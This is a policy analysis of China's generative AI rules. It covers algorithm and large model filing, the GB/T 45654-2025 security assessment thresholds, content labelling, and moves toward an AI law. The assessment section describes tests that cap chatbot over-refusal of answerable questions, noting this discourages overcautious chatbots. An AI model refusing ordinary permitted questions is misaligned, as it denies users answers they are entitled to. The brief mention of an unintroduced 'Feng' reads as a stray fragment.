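Under the algorithm recommendation rules, a company files through a CAC website within ten working days of starting its service. The Guangzhou guide describes two stages, in which the company first submits its own details and then, once officials approve them, those of the algorithm. The company uploads a signed undertaking, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment, and a public description of how the algorithm works and what it is for.

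If the filing documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office must issue a filing number within thirty working days. If they are incomplete, it must refuse the filing and give reasons within the same period. The company must display the number, report any changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

The filing review is a check for completeness. The filing article gives officials no express power to reject an algorithm because they think it harmful, though they can inspect the service later and order corrections. A company that fails to file faces a warning and an order to comply. If it refuses or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The Interim Measures contain no fine of their own, but a chatbot company that does not file still risks this one because the algorithm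 recommendation rules directly cover "generation and synthesis" algorithms.

### The filing that works like an approval

The generative AI service filing, often called "large model filing", is much more demanding. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company obtains a form from the provincial CAC office, assesses its own service, and returns the form with a security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without, so that officials can examine the model both ways.

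The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the service. If the service fails, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the national CAC does its own document and technical reviews before issuing a number. A company that fails at this level has to file again. The guide sets no time limit for any of these steps.

Registration is a lighter procedure for apps and functions that directly call a model already on file. The company submits much the same documents, except the security assessment report. Under the guide, registrations go through both levels of the CAC, but the CAC's latest notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), assigns them to local offices.

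The legal basis for the large model filing is doubtful. China's Administrative Licensing Law defines a licence as permission to carry on a particular activity, granted after officials examine an application. Ministries cannot create a licence by departmental rule. A company that applies for a filing number, undergoes two rounds of tests and waits for the result before launching appears to be seeking a licence. The CAC could reply that the review is how officials check the security assessment, which Article 17 requires. That would justify the tests, but it is harder to see how it would justify making the company wait to launch.

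This is a question for an administrative lawyer, but Feng's answer is unknown. Feng's views on the security assessment and the overlapping rules are also unknown. Any reforms Feng proposed are unknown too, so there is no basis for saying that later Chinese rules match them.

Liu Tianlong (2025), a master's student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed, the scope of what companies must file is unclear, and public disclosure is inadequate. Liu would treat algorithm filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act of recording that does not itself grant or remove rights. That suits the completeness check in the algorithm recommendation rules, but would not suit the large model filing, because a refusal there can stop a launch.

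*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* ("The filing of generative AI algorithms: present state and future directions") proposes that filing authorities receive documents and review procedure, then supervise companies through random inspections and ratings of their compliance records. This would speed up launches and suit products that change every few months. If this approach also replaced the large model filing, regulators would lose their chance to find a badly unsafe model before the public uses it.

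### What the security assessment measures

In 2023, companies could not tell from Article 17 what score their models had to reach. The national cybersecurity standards committee gave the first detailed answer in TC260-003, a technical document dated 29 February 2024. Jia Kai, a governance scholar, points out in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* ("Clarifying the logic of algorithm security assessment") that the document was not binding but was the first from a national body to set out the substance of a security assessment.

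Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing system, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy officials some other way. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which all develop models, helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medical information. The limits on training data apply to the first four groups, which contain 29 of the 31 risks.

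| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% unlawful or harmful |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
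| Generated answers, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 test questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text. The other figures come from an annex that is only for reference.

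With a pass rate of 90%, the public should still see far fewer than one bad answer in ten. The test questions target the listed risks, and the standard applies the rate to the model's output before any filtering. Providers must also screen what users type.

A sample of 1,000 questions measures the pass rate to within about two percentage points, so chance has little effect on the result. The provider's choice of questions matters more. Its collection must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk concerning socialist values or discrimination but only 20 for each other risk. If a collection of 2,000 had 20 questions on privacy, a model could fail them all and lose about one percentage point. This supports Angela Zhang's view that the Chinese rules protect the public less than their length suggests. Officials can correct for this weakness by asking their own questions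 through the test accounts.

The limit on refusals discourages overcautious chatbots. The test questions must cover China's political system, culture and history, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a general model that declined every question about Chinese history would fail. There is no pass rate for accuracy, and the assessor checks only whether the company's technical plan includes measures to improve it. The chatbot in the Hangzhou case could therefore have passed this assessment while giving wrong information about universities.

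The standard is more precise about when providers may train on users' conversations, which the Interim Measures leave vague. They must have a record of each user's authorisation and offer a way to opt out, such as a setting within four clicks of the main screen. They must also repeat the security assessment after an important update to the model, which partly answers the objection that a review before launch soon goes out of date.

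### One chatbot under three sets of rules

A public chatbot normally falls under the Interim Measures because it generates content for the public, under the deep synthesis rules because it simulates dialogue, and under the algorithm recommendation rules because its model is a "generation and synthesis" algorithm. The Interim Measures take their filing procedure from the algorithm recommendation rules and their labelling duty (Article 12) from the deep synthesis rules.

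The older rules affected ChatGPT products before the Interim Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 such apps on 31 July 2023. In its message to developers, the store cited the deep synthesis rules and the need for a licence from the industry ministry.

The three sets of rules classify companies differently. The algorithm recommendation rules regulate only companies that provide recommendation services. The deep synthesis rules regulate both service providers and technical supporters, a category the Interim Measures lack. According to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of China's AI rules, both providers and technical supporters must file their algorithms if the service meets the public-opinion test.

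The difference matters for a developer that sells its model only to other businesses. It is unclear whether such a developer serves "the public" under the Interim Measures, and it may not count as supplying information to users under the algorithm recommendation rules. But it is a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules, so it may still have to file its algorithm.

Algorithm filing may take place up to ten working days after launch, while large model filing comes before launch. A company that read only the text of Article 17 could reasonably believe it was free to launch first and file afterwards.

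### Two companies, two routes

Suppose company A trains a model and opens its own chatbot to the public. Company B builds a travel app that sends users' questions to A's filed model through a programming interface. If both services meet the public-opinion test, their paperwork is as follows.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Submits a full report | Submits no report |
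| Review of the service | Files with the provincial office and then the national CAC | Registers with the local CAC office |
| Algorithm filing | Files as a provider, and as a technical supporter for the model it supplies to B | Files as the provider of the app |
| Public notice | Displays its model's name and filing number, and its algorithm filing number | Displays the name of A's model with the filing or registration number, and its own algorithm filing number |

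Company B's route is shorter because officials have already tested A's model. But Article 17 doesn't distinguish between the two companies, so as worded, B must still carry out a security assessment even if nobody asks for the report. B's app can also create risks of its own, for example if B's instructions to the model lead it to invent hotel reviews.

B could lose the shorter route if it retrains the model on its own material, because registration is for services that call a filed model "directly". A company that builds on a downloaded, unfiled model, which Meta's LLaMA might be, would presumably also need the full filing. This settles some of the uncertainty Pi found about foreign models, although a filing number does not prove that all the training data was lawful.

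Registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while filings rose by two-thirds. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 filed services and 435 registered ones at the end of 2025. The CAC's notice gives 1,245 filed and 955 registered by 31 October 2026.

These totals probably cover only part of the market. In the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly"), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services filed and registered by October, though some of the 14,000 may have broken rules unrelated to filing.

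### Labels on AI output

The earlier deep synthesis rules required a company that generated synthetic material to label it, conspicuously where it might mislead the public. The earlier algorithm recommendation rules required a platform that found unlabelled synthetic material to label it before distributing it further. Neither set of rules specified how the platform should recognise such material.

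Measures in force since 1 September 2025 connect the two duties. The company that generates a file adds a visible or audible label where the deep synthesis rules require one, and puts a hidden label in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file). The hidden label identifies the material as synthetic and names the provider. Platforms check the metadata of what users upload and, if they find a hidden label, tell viewers that the material is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label, the platform marks the material as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it synthetic, and as suspected AI-generated when only other traces suggest AI.

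A screenshot normally loses the file's metadata, and text copied from a chatbot carries none. Providers may also supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The system should therefore work better against carelessness than against deliberate deception. Regulators have had to pursue these gaps directly, and Merits & Tree's February 2026 newsletter lists a crackdown on false information spread without AI labels. Companies must also include material on their labels when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, traces this requirement back to the algorithm recommendation rules.

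### Human-like services and a general AI law

The measures on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the CAC did not need a new register for them. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, one offers human-like interaction and three run on mobile phones, according to the CAC's notice.

Models on phones are harder to supervise because they can work offline, without the filters on a company's servers. GB/T 45654-2025 therefore requires a filter on the device. The provider must update it whenever the phone is connected, but a user who stays offline can keep an old filter indefinitely.

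A general AI law has made less progress. By 2024 two groups of scholars had published drafts, and *人工智能法* (2024), a forum on the subject in a Beihang University journal, described support for legislation as the mainstream academic view but noted disputes over the law's aims, structure and rules. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Basic questions of AI legislation"), thinks the conditions for a unified law are not yet fully in place. Mei argues that lawmakers are still changing their approach, that law responds to technology late and only in part, and that a unified statute would need to be both new and systematic.

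The government has moved closer to the side that favours legislation. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI development, ethics and risk supervision, and in July the state planning commission called for faster work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Mei's caution is persuasive for detailed technical duties, which would soon become outdated if written into a statute. It is less persuasive for the large model filing, because legislators could decide now whether officials may stop a launch and how long their review may take, and leave the test scores to standards.
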